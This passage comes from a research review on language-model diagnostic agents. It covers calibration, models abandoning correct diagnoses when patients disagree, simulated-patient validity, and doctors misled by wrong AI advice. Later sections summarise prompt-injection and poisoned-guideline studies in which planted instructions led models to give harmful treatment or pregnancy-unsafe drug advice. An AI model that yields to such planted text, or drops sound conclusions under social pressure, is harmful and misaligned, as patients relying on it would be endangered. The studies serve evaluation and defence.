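Agreement between reruns can be high even when the symptoms don't settle the diagnosis. A model that has learned to associate fever mainly with flu may answer "flu" every time, even if fever is the only symptom it has been given. Agreement also depends on the randomness setting. Liu and colleagues set it close to zero, so their reruns would have agreed almost perfectly even if the model gave two diseases similar probabilities.

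Stated confidence tracked accuracy best overall. For GPT-4.1, the simplest version of this measure correlated with accuracy at 0.98 to 0.99 on all three datasets. The simplest measure of agreement correlated at 0.83 on exam questions but only 0.11 and 0.36 on the two sets of doctor–patient dialogues.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each is calculated from only six averages, one per level of information, and both confidence and accuracy tend to rise with more information. A model whose confidence rose from 95% to 98% while its accuracy rose from 20% to 60% could have a perfect correlation and still be very poorly calibrated. When Ren and colleagues tested how well each measure separated right from wrong diagnoses, stated confidence did well on the dialogues but poorly on the exam questions.

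Calibration seems least reliable when the evidence conflicts. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a model was right every time in most conditions and, if anything, slightly underconfident. When features of Alzheimer-type dementia competed with features of depression, it was right in only four of nine trials (44.4%), but its average stated confidence was 72.8%. Because there were so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy is wide, from about 19% to 73%, and just includes the average stated confidence.

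A larger test used documents that researchers had tampered with. Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues, in *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, gave 21 models 500 cases, each with a genuine guideline and an altered copy. One alteration, for example, deleted a warning about penicillin allergy. The model had to choose the more trustworthy version and state its confidence. Results for four models released in 2025 show how much the usefulness of that figure varies:

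| Model | Correct choices | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 78.2% | 59% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.8% | 75% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 56.4% | 67% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.6% | 88% | 90% |

DeepSeek Reasoner was badly calibrated, with an average confidence of 54% and an accuracy of 78% over all the cases. But its confidence was noticeably lower when it was wrong, so a user who knew this could tell doubtful choices from solid ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash's confidence was no better than chance for telling them apart, and was slightly higher when the model was wrong.

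A table in the appendix shows that 12 of the 21 models had significantly different confidence for right and wrong choices at the 0.05 level, and 10 did after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. This contradicts the appendix's written conclusion that only GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 had a significant difference.

Training can make confident errors rarer. In *From Answers to Arguments* (2026), wrong answers labelled high confidence made up 17.4% of all answers from a conventionally trained model and 3.1% from one trained with a new method. Some of that improvement may come from using the label sparingly, since a model that never claimed high confidence would score 0% on this measure. The new model's high-confidence answers were right 82.2% of the time, which together with the 3.1% figure implies that only about 17% of its answers had the label.

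### Confidence under pressure

Models can abandon a diagnosis even when they report high confidence in it. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, models rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5 on every turn. When the patient asked only neutral questions, seven of the nine models gave up a leading diagnosis rated 5 in at most 11.4% of conversations. When the patient disagreed without naming another disease, the rate ranged from 26.7% for MedGemma-27B to 93.5% for Llama 3.1 8B.

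The rating was somewhat informative, because every model gave up diagnoses it rated 5 less often than those it rated lower. But nearly all leading diagnoses received a 4 or 5, so a user could learn little from the rating. The researchers repeated the analysis for six open models with confidence taken from word probabilities and got similar results, so the coarse scale doesn't explain the collapse.

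The Jensen–Shannon distance measures how much the whole list of five diagnoses changed. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. For Claude Sonnet 5, the distance between the first and last lists was 0.16 with neutral questions and 0.67 after disagreement alone.

Measuring calibration only at the end of a conversation would not show when it broke down. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026), which is not specific to medicine, tracks expected calibration error at each turn. This is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bands of answers grouped by confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each band. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 90% confidence and 50 with 60%, and gets 30 right in each band. The gaps are 30 and 0 percentage points, so the error is 15 points. The researchers found that persuasion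 by the user can make calibration worse as the conversation goes on.

### Knowing when to stop asking

Confidence affects the consultation when it determines whether the doctor agent asks another question. In *MeDxAgent* (2026), the standard consultation ends once the diagnosing agent states a confidence of at least 95%. Other systems use lower thresholds. With a threshold of 80%, the agent in the worked example would have continued the consultation before the hint, when its confidence in its leading diagnosis was 50%. After the hint, it would have stopped at 85% and diagnosed panic disorder, perhaps without ordering the thyroid tests.

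*MeDxAgent* also tests a version that ignores confidence and always uses all 20 turns. Another version shows the current candidate diagnoses to the agent that writes the questions. This should help the agent choose questions that distinguish between the candidates, but seeing the list early could anchor it on a weak first guess, so *MeDxAgent* varies the turn at which the agent first sees the list.

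Kesmen and colleagues add two safeguards to a probability threshold. Their statistical program must complete a minimum number of turns before it can diagnose, and it gives no diagnosis if no disease has reached the threshold by the last turn. These rules prevent hasty diagnoses and forced guesses, but not errors caused by invented symptoms.

Models that diagnose too early would often have reached the correct diagnosis with more evidence. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) examines cases in which a model gave a wrong diagnosis before the turn that annotators had marked as decisive. When the same model saw the evidence up to that turn, it ranked the correct diagnosis first in 49.2% to 78.4% of these cases, depending on the model. The prompt did not include the model's earlier answer, and a doctor agent that had already announced its diagnosis might revise it less readily.

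*Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) measures premature closure against a human standard. Psychiatrists marked the earliest section of each case at which they had enough information for a diagnosis. The model read the sections one at a time, and a judge model classified each reply as a diagnosis, a request for clarification or an abstention. Comparing the section at which the model diagnosed with the one the psychiatrists marked shows how early the model diagnosed, and the judge model doesn't have to decide how much evidence was enough.

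Models can learn to choose better moments to stop asking questions. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) started with a small model that rarely chose to stop, no matter how much it had learned about the patient. Ordinary fine-tuning on examples taught it to stop as the conversation got longer, apparently regardless of what the patient had said.

The CaRT method instead trains a model on pairs of conversations that differ only in the last question and answer. In one, that exchange raises a separate model's diagnostic success rate by at least 50 percentage points, and the correct decision is to stop asking questions. In the other, a less useful exchange leaves the success rate below 30%, and the correct decision is to continue. After this training, the model was most likely to stop when it received a decisive answer. Adding an estimate of its own confidence did not significantly improve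 the results further.

On unfamiliar skin conditions, CaRT still beat a rule that stops after a fixed number of questions, though by a smaller margin. The untrained model and the ordinarily fine-tuned one did worse than that rule. CaRT does not protect against a lying patient, because a false answer can look as decisive as a true one. To address this, the training pairs would have to include misleading answers that the model should question further.

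### Signals that could warn a clinician

Counts of tests, diagnoses and disagreements have no demonstrated link to errors in these experiments, so they would make poor warning signs. A high confidence figure is not much more useful on its own, because a wrong hint can produce one.

A change in diagnosis without any new finding is a more promising warning sign. Software could record the leading diagnosis and its probability before and after each message, and alert the clinician when, for example, the probability of panic disorder jumps from 30% to 85% because a colleague suggested it. Good advice would set off the same alert, so the alert is only a reason to recheck the evidence. *To Agree or To Be Right?* (2026), which tests medical models that read images, suggests a way to rank such changes. Its score gives more weight to an abandoned answer if the model was initially confident in it.

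When the clinician's own opinion might be causing an error, the system could run the case again without it. Different diagnoses would suggest that the opinion changed the answer, which repeated runs with the opinion included might never reveal. Running each version several times would help rule out ordinary variation. This comparison doesn't work for a false symptom, because nobody knows which of the patient's statements to remove.

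For patients' accounts, a list of the evidence may be more useful than a single number. Ren and colleagues built a system, MedConf, that looks up the typical symptoms of the proposed disease and marks each as supported, missing or contradicted, based on what the patient has said. In their example, the model proposes appendicitis for a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever. MedConf gives a confidence of only 30 out of 100 because other important signs are missing, and the clinician can then check for them. An invented symptom would still count as support, but an examination or blood test result that didn't fit the patient's account could appear on the same list as a contradiction.

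## What the simulations show about patient safety

The simulations mostly measure whether a misleading remark changes a doctor agent's diagnosis. A remark that lowers the agent's accuracy in a simulation would harm a real patient only if someone made a similar remark in a real consultation, the model changed its diagnosis, a clinician or patient acted on the new diagnosis, and the mistake affected the patient's health.

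Suppose that a colleague or patient says something misleading in 100 of every 1,000 consultations, and that the remark changes a language model's diagnosis from correct to wrong in 10 of those 100. If the clinician accepts 5 of the 10 wrong diagnoses, and 1 of those 5 leads to an injury, misleading remarks harm one patient in 1,000. In a simulation where every consultation contains such a remark, the model's accuracy would fall by 10 percentage points. These figures are invented, and the harm would be much greater if nobody checked the diagnoses or if the missed disease could kill within hours.

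The 10-point loss is itself only as reliable as the patient agent that supplied the symptoms and the judge that graded the diagnosis.

### Patient agents that follow a script

Three clinicians rated the realism of 20 AgentClinic dialogues on a scale from 1 to 10. Schmidgall and colleagues report averages of 6.7 for the patient agent, 6.3 for the measurement agent and 6.2 for the doctor agent, whose empathy scored 5.8. The clinicians complained that patient agents talked too much and repeated the doctor's questions, and that the measurement agent sometimes left out values from a blood test. These scores are hard to interpret because the clinicians did not rate any transcripts of real consultations. Their initials match those of three of the article's co-authors, so the ratings are not independent.

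Luo and colleagues checked only whether patient agents followed their scripts. A judge model assessed 100 MedDialBench dialogues, 70 of which called for difficult behavior. In 66 of those 70 (94.3%), the patient agent showed every behavior in its script, and it showed no unscripted difficult behavior in any of the 100. Without this check, a doctor agent that withstands false symptoms would look the same as one whose patient agent never invented any.

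The choice of patient model matters a great deal. In a pilot test, Claude Opus 4.5 carried out all nine scripted behaviors, while GPT-5.1 carried out only two. If GPT-5.1 had played the patients, the doctor agents would probably have seemed more robust.

A simulated patient can follow its script closely without behaving like a real patient. Luo and colleagues kept each behavior fixed for the whole dialogue to measure its effect, but a real patient who starts out guarded may relax after a few questions or become more guarded.

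Patient agents can also reveal too much. Medical schools use them to train students, and *Robustness of a Large Language Model (LLM)–Based Virtual Patient* (Harada, 2026) tested one such agent in 100 interviews based on five invented cases. Its answers matched the case files closely, scoring 0.947 out of 1, but about 0.6 times per interview it revealed something it should have withheld, such as a diagnosis or a test result. Such a leak in an injection experiment would raise baseline accuracy and could cancel the effect of a wrong suggestion. AgentClinic and MedDialBench avoid the most serious leaks because their patient agents never receive the diagnosis.

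### Exam cases and everyday remarks

Many of the experiments use MedQA cases, which the models may have seen in training. Schmidgall and colleagues acknowledge this, but suggest that it may not matter much because MedQA scores only weakly predicted AgentClinic scores. That isn't very reassuring, because a model could have memorized a case and still be bad at holding the conversation. Memorization could also make a model look more resistant to misleading text than it would be with a new patient, which may have happened with the older journal cases that Lopez and colleagues used. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) also suspect memorization, because a median of 94% of initially correct MedQA answers failed after an automated search found a damaging change to the question. This figure is a worst case, not a typical error rate.

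The details of an exam case point to one answer, so there is a lot of evidence against a wrong suggestion. Real patients often arrive with a few vague symptoms that fit several diseases, and a colleague's hunch might sway a model more easily when there is little evidence against it.

Some of the difficult patient behaviors simulated in MedDialBench are more common in real life than others. Luo and colleagues cite research in which 60–81% of patients said they had withheld relevant information from a clinician. They also cite rates of 15–50%, depending on the context, for clinical assessments that involve exaggerated or invented symptoms. Exaggerating a real pain is milder than inventing a symptom that points to another disease, so full fabrication is presumably rarer than that range suggests. Withholding is common, but in the simulations it reduced accuracy less than half as much as fabrication,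 which did the most damage and may be one of the less common behaviors.

For clinicians' remarks, there is evidence from the lists that real doctors wrote in the trial by Everett and colleagues, which Lopez and colleagues gave to GPT-4o. The table compares the results with those from the journal cases, by how often the model's answer shared at least three items with the clinician's:

| Source of the clinician's reasoning | Shared items | Model alone | After reading the clinician |
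|---|---|---|---|
| Journal cases, 21 configurations | Diagnoses | 65.8% | 93.5% |
| Journal cases, 21 configurations | Next steps | 20.3% | 53.8% |
| Doctors in the trial, GPT-4o only | Diagnoses | 8.3% | 79.4% |
| Doctors in the trial, GPT-4o only | Next steps | 12.6% | 75.2% |

The shift towards the clinician's list therefore occurs with real doctors as well as with the polished reasoning in journal cases. It looks larger with the doctors, but the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. GPT-4o was also among the most imitative models on the journal cases, and the trial covered only six cases. The doctors also seem to have named about three diagnoses each, so sharing three would mean sharing the whole list, which would explain why the overlap started so low.

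### What agreement between judges means

To check their judge model, Luo and colleagues had a second model grade 220 of the same cases. They report the agreement between the two as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two judges would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose each judge accepts 60 of 100 diagnoses. If they chose at random, both would accept 36 (0.6 × 0.6) and both would reject 16 (0.4 × 0.4), so they would agree on 52. If they actually agree on 94, kappa is (0.94 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.875. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

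The two judges in MedDialBench had an agreement score of 0.882 on whether a diagnosis was correct, but only 0.469 on whether false information from the patient had caused a wrong diagnosis. In the example, a score of 0.469 would mean agreeing on about 75 of 100 cases. Luo and colleagues therefore treat the second measure as exploratory. Their main result compares accuracy with and without each behavior, so it doesn't depend on that measure.

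Two models can agree and both be wrong, for example if both accept "overactive thyroid" as a correct diagnosis of Graves' disease. Luo and colleagues compared three candidate judges with their own labels on 15 dialogues. All three matched every label for whether the diagnosis was correct, but on whether the patient had misled the doctor agent, they matched between 20% and 100% of the labels. Qwen3-Max, which the researchers chose, matched 100%, but they had revised the judges' instructions seven times in the process, so new dialogues would be a fairer test.

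A judge that makes the same mistakes with and without an injection mainly shrinks the measured effect. The comparison is less reliable if the injection changes the kind of answer being judged. After a wrong hint, a doctor agent might diagnose a Graves' disease case as "panic disorder, although Graves' disease should be excluded". A lenient judge would count that as correct and a strict one would not, so the size of the measured effect would depend on which judge the researchers had picked.

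### Members of the public in place of patient agents

In the most direct test of simulated patients, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) replaced them with people. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, they recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked each to imagine being in everyday medical scenarios. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five levels of care, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a health website.

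The researchers also gave the scenarios straight to the models, and then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants:

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models reading the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated participants consulting the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People consulting the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

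The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control group as among people who used a model. The two groups did about equally well at choosing the level of care.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of their conversations with people, roughly 26 percentage points less often than when they read the whole scenario. This was partly because people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that the first message gave only part of the necessary information in 16 of them. The person added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16.

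Accuracy fell by at least another 34 percentage points between the model's mention of a relevant condition and the person's final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions people included in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so they chose among the suggestions hardly better than chance. A simulated clinic that ends with the doctor agent's diagnosis leaves out this second loss.

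The simulated participants also poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. Bean and colleagues fitted a line for each model to predict people's scores from simulated ones across the ten scenarios. A slope of 1 would mean that a scenario 10 points harder for simulated participants was 10 points harder for people, and a slope of 0 would mean no relationship. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01. The margins of error ran from ±0.29 to ±0.51, so a weak relationship is still possible. The simulated participants behaved much more uniformly than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, their choice of care was right all ten times or wrong all ten times.

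This is a reason to distrust absolute accuracy figures from injection experiments. Differences between runs with and without an injection may be more reliable, because both use the same patient agent, but nobody has shown this. Researchers could test whether a fabricating human harms diagnosis as much as a fabricating model by having trained actors follow some of the MedDialBench scripts with the same doctor agents.

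The trial also differed from real practice. The participants weren't ill, and the models date from 2024. The models were advisers that people could question freely, whereas a doctor agent is instructed to take a history and might have drawn out more of the missing symptoms. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on their own, but say it is unclear whether people using them would do better. They recommend that developers, policymakers and regulators make testing with human users a foundation for evaluating such systems before release.

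### Doctors who receive wrong advice

A doctor who reads the model's diagnosis before anyone acts on it may catch an error. Several experiments have tested this by giving doctors advice the researchers knew was wrong.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All the physicians were trained to use AI and could choose to consult a language model's recommendations. According to the protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, one group's recommendations contained deliberate errors in some cases, and the control group's did not. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the errors affected three of the six cases, and that average diagnostic accuracy was 73.3% in the group given the errors and 84.9% in the control group.

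The gap of 11.6 percentage points is an average over all six cases. If both groups of physicians did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the errors lowered performance by about 23 points on the other three. AI-Rx reports a 14-point drop, which may be an adjusted figure, and attributes it to "AI exposure". But both groups had access to the model's recommendations, so the trial measures the effect of errors in the advice and can't show whether physicians would have done better without the model.

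An older experiment found a much larger effect with a different kind of system. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. In practice, a product that was wrong 30% of the time would probably lose its users' trust quickly, so these figures are better evidence of how much misplaced trust can reduce accuracy than of how often it does so.

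Doctors also fail to use good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Physicians with a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without one. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Less experienced users may gain more. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students without one.

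The form of the advice can affect how well doctors judge it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared several formats in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*. As summarized in *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, physicians did best when the model explained its reasoning step by step, and were more likely to follow wrong suggestions when it listed possible diagnoses, which is the format Lopez and colleagues asked their models to use.

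In all these experiments with wrong advice, the researchers planted the errors. In practice, the doctor might make the error first and the model might repeat it. That error would be harder to catch than a planted one because the doctor already believes it. Testing this would require doctors to enter their own first impressions, receive the model's actual reply and then give a final diagnosis. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* comes closer to this than most, since its voice-based assistant made suggestions while physicians were still questioning the patient. The paper reports a sign of overreliance.

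### Wrong answers and harmful answers

Patient safety depends on the care recommended as well as the diagnosis. If the doctor agent in the invented case wrongly diagnoses panic disorder but still orders thyroid tests, the mistake delays the right diagnosis by a few days. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, the models on their own nearly always named a relevant condition but often chose the wrong level of care. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room.

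The results of research on planted instructions, or prompt injection, depend heavily on the threshold researchers set for harm. In *MPIB*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) placed such instructions either in the user's message or in a document the system had retrieved, such as a supposed guideline. A judge model then rated the harm in each answer from 0 to 4. They count an attack as successful at a rating of 2 or more, and as a severe harm event at 3 or more.

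When instructions were hidden in retrieved documents, the attacks succeeded equally often (59.4%) against two of the models, Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama 3.1 70B. But severe harm occurred in 1.6% of Qwen's answers and 37.5% of Llama's, a difference a hospital would have missed if it had compared only success rates. The percentages fit a sample of 64 attacks per model, which would mean 38 successes for each, with one severe harm event for Qwen and 24 for Llama.

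When the instruction was in the user's message, the rates of success and severe harm were much closer, at 79.1% and 68.7% for Qwen. Lee and colleagues explain that direct instructions more often led to concrete decisions about treatment, dose or urgency, while instructions in documents more often affected framing and citations.

Both measures come from the same scale, so the gap between them is the share of answers rated exactly 2. This gap separates moderate from severe harm, and doesn't show how often a model followed an instruction without doing any harm. The judge produced unreadable output in 27.2% of its ratings across all models and defenses, and Lee and colleagues counted each of these as the worst outcome. Some of the difference between Qwen and Llama could come from that rule. Two medical experts who rated 300 answers agreed on whether the harm was severe in 97.3% of them, though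 their kappa on the full scale was 0.62. Like the judge, they rated text and had no data on patient outcomes.

Instructions planted in controlled dialogues have also led commercial models to recommend drugs that are dangerous in pregnancy, and the unsafe advice often continued in later turns. These attacks are deliberate, so their success rates can't be added to the losses in diagnostic accuracy caused by honest mistakes from colleagues and patients.

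### A trial with real patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) measured patient outcomes in a trial that randomized 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without a language model in the electronic record system. The model read the officer's notes during the consultation and commented on them, with a red alert if something looked wrong or harmful. It did not talk to patients.

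The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, judged by experts. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the model and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure with the model were 0.77 times the odds without it, but the 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) includes 1, which would mean no difference. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were spread unevenly across the 16 clinics. The largest clinic, for example, contributed 1,088 patients with the model and 401 without it.

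An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged 918 mostly or definitely safe and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases and partly in 573, and the panel considered their decision about the advice justified in only 284. Officers who ignore alerts avoid the few unsafe ones but also lose the benefit of the many sound ones. Their response seems the opposite of that in the Pakistan trial, where physicians accepted too much. One difference is that the red alerts flagged as wrong something the officers had already written, while the physicians in Pakistan received suggestions for cases they were still working out.

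Agweyu and colleagues found no serious adverse event that they could attribute to the model. Fourteen patients were hospitalized or died with the model in use, and 17 without it. The researchers warn that the trial was too small to detect rare harms and that this result doesn't show the two arms were equally safe. Their estimate for treatment failure ranges from 13 fewer to 1 more per 1,000 patients, so the trial couldn't rule out even the one injury per 1,000 in the invented example above. Detecting a modest difference in hospitalizations and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

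The records from this trial could still be used to answer the smaller question of how often the model challenged a wrong diagnosis in the officer's notes. The model read those notes before commenting, so a wrong diagnosis in them acted much like an injected prompt. The panel reviewed only consultations in which the model had raised a red alert, which leaves out those where it accepted the officer's mistake. Reviewing a random sample of all consultations with a wrong diagnosis in the notes would include both the errors it challenged and those it accepted.
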